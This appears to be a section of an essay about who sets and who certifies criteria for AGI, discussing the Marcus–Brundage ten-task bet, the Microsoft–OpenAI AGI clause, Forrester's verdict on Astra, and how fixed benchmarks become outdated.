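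### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set out the terms of a bet on ten tasks, grouped by the level of human ability involved. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, had objected to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expected rapid progress.

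| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
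| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; convert published proofs into a form that software can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten completely separate systems. A panel of judges that both sides agree on will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system that does it.

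Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000 from Marcus. Someone taking Brundage's side only for the money would have to be at least 91% sure of winning. But both men promised to donate their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the result affects only who picks the charities. This makes the odds weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they would be in a bet for personal gain. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance that Brundage would win.

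On the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called Astra impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. Three days later, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, he estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the criteria.

The evidence on Astra bears on at least two tasks. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to learning new video games, although small grid games are far from "almost any" game. AGI Society reports OpenAI's statement that Astra helped to formalize and check a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. That is relevant to converting proofs, but it is only one example, and a more capable internal model had produced the proof. Marcus also has a stake in the answer, which is why the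 judges decide. Brundage has until the end of 2027, so a low count for Astra doesn't refute his forecast.

The research firm Forrester objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The eight-task threshold supports this objection, because even a system that did all six of the easier tasks would need two from the hardest group, which hardly any person could manage. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and did not say that fewer would show its absence. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AGI had arrived by some more modest definition.

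Others have used the list to support a claim it doesn't fit. Roytburg uses it to make the standard of a "well-educated adult" concrete, and includes the Oscar-caliber screenplay among the things such an adult can do. Roytburg quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who concluded that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin could be right, but AI's failure to write such a screenplay is poor evidence, since most well-educated adults couldn't write one either. His own trial is more relevant to an ordinary adult's abilities. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours.

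### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The meaning of AGI in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI affected what each company was owed. According to a summary of the article by Kahn, a system only had to be capable of generating the reported $100 billion in profits. The figure is exact, but whether a system can reach it is a forecast until the system has earned the money. Profits also depend on the market. Halperin told Roytburg that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic could leave the AI industry like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but are less profitable than Google or Apple. A system that could do nearly all office work might therefore miss the threshold because rivals sold something similar, and a narrow product with no competitors might reach it.

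Under the original arrangement, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had rights only to technology developed before that point. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI achieved AGI sooner. But OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI, so verification would still benefit OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

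The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer settle the matter alone. But the announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel or what definition its members would apply. If the members must choose a definition after seeing the system, that choice can decide the outcome, even if none of them has a financial interest in it.

### Who sets the criterion and who gains from a yes

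An interested party can also publish a criterion in advance and still be the only judge of whether it has been met. In August 2025, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It predicted that a first stage, "competent AGI", would arrive between 2026 and 2030. In September 2026, Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Astra had reached this stage.

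Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria more than a year before Astra. But the criteria contain no tasks or pass marks, and Forrester applied them itself. It judged Astra to be just over the threshold on two of the three abilities, and described collaboration as the "thin leg". The first stage only requires a system to be effective within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "general". The verdict supports Forrester's earlier forecast and helps it sell a report and consulting sessions, so it would be more credible if someone else had applied the criteria.

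*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is at the opposite extreme. Its participants avoided the term AGI and bet on whether US real output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year, compared with its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The side that expects such growth staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance is 20%. Government statisticians will publish the figures whoever wins. This criterion is clear, but it covers only one possible effect of AI. Regulation or slow adoption might prevent such growth even after a general system arrives.

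| Criterion | Who set it | Who applies it | Who gains from a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI on Metaculus | The question's author | Whoever demonstrates a system, its developers, or the author and two experts he chooses | Developers, through publicity |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Both sides of the bet | Judges acceptable to both | Brundage, mainly in reputation |
| AGI clause, October 2025 terms | Microsoft and OpenAI | OpenAI declares AGI and a panel verifies it | OpenAI |
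| Competent AGI (Forrester) | Forrester | Forrester | Forrester, and companies that sell AI |
| Growth of 15% (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*) | Both sides of the bet | Government statisticians | The side that expects fast growth |
| No hallucinations in legal tools | Vendors made the claim; researchers set the test | The researchers | The vendors |

The bets have a useful safeguard: people with opposite interests had to agree on the terms. The weakest provision in the table lets Metaculus accept a developer's own statement. The statement must be credible, but a credible developer could still benefit from a generous reading of "unified" or "reliably". Brockman's general remarks would not be enough, since he did not claim that Astra meets the four criteria.

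Independent certification therefore requires outside experts who receive the definition and the failure condition before they see the results, have access to every run, and earn the same fee whatever they decide. They should also publish their reasons, so that the losing side can point out errors. Few people both know enough about advanced AI to do this work and have no ties to a company that builds it. Aguilera Briones's adjudication framework includes the questions of who certifies a definition and who has an interest in it, and answering them would at least reveal such ties.

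### When a fixed criterion becomes outdated

The main objection to fixing a criterion is that its wording becomes outdated as technology changes. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" did not anticipate how well systems would do using text statistics, and the Metaculus question depends on a contest that no longer exists. Developers who know the exact tasks can also train for them, and they have more time to do so the longer the criterion stays fixed. A system may then meet the criterion as worded without having the general ability it was meant to test.

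A criterion can lose its meaning when someone improves the test it refers to. Epoch AI published its corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. Metaculus had asked about scores before September in *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, but it annulled the part on FrontierMath Tier 4. The correction may have been the reason, because scores on the old and new problems are not equivalent.

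Defenders of fixed criteria can reply that people may still revise a criterion if they date the change, give a reason that doesn't depend on who passed, and apply the new version only to later claims. Marcus did roughly this when he moved from one bet to another. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) proposed a bet that required AI to do three of five tasks. The later requirement of eight out of ten is stricter, but it belongs to a new bet with its own terms.

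Marcus and Brundage also changed a task within their bet. It originally required AI to convert "arbitrary" mathematical proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries, or that can be traced back to it with a little extra reading. The system must convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right. If the judges drew the papers at random, a perfect result would support a success rate of at least 86% on papers of that kind, by the same calculation as for 20 task families. The original wording is still visible beside the change, and the reason for the change is public, but the clarification is undated and leaves the permitted amount of extra reading "TBA".

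When revisions apply only to later claims, a pass on a flawed version still counts. Suppose a system passes version 1 of a test in 2026, and researchers then find that version 1 rewards a shortcut. The pass stays on the record, and the developer can keep advertising it. Testers can reduce the harm by always giving the version number and by running the old system on version 2 to see whether the shortcut explains its success. A badly worded contract clause is harder to fix, because the party that benefits from it has no reason to accept a better one.

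Revisions can also go on indefinitely. ARC Prize, for example, could keep replacing each version of its benchmark that is solved. Whoever sets a criterion can prevent this by announcing a final date or a maximum number of revisions. Marcus and Brundage set a date, so their judges must decide what was feasible by the end of 2027, even if they take months to rule and systems improve in the meantime.
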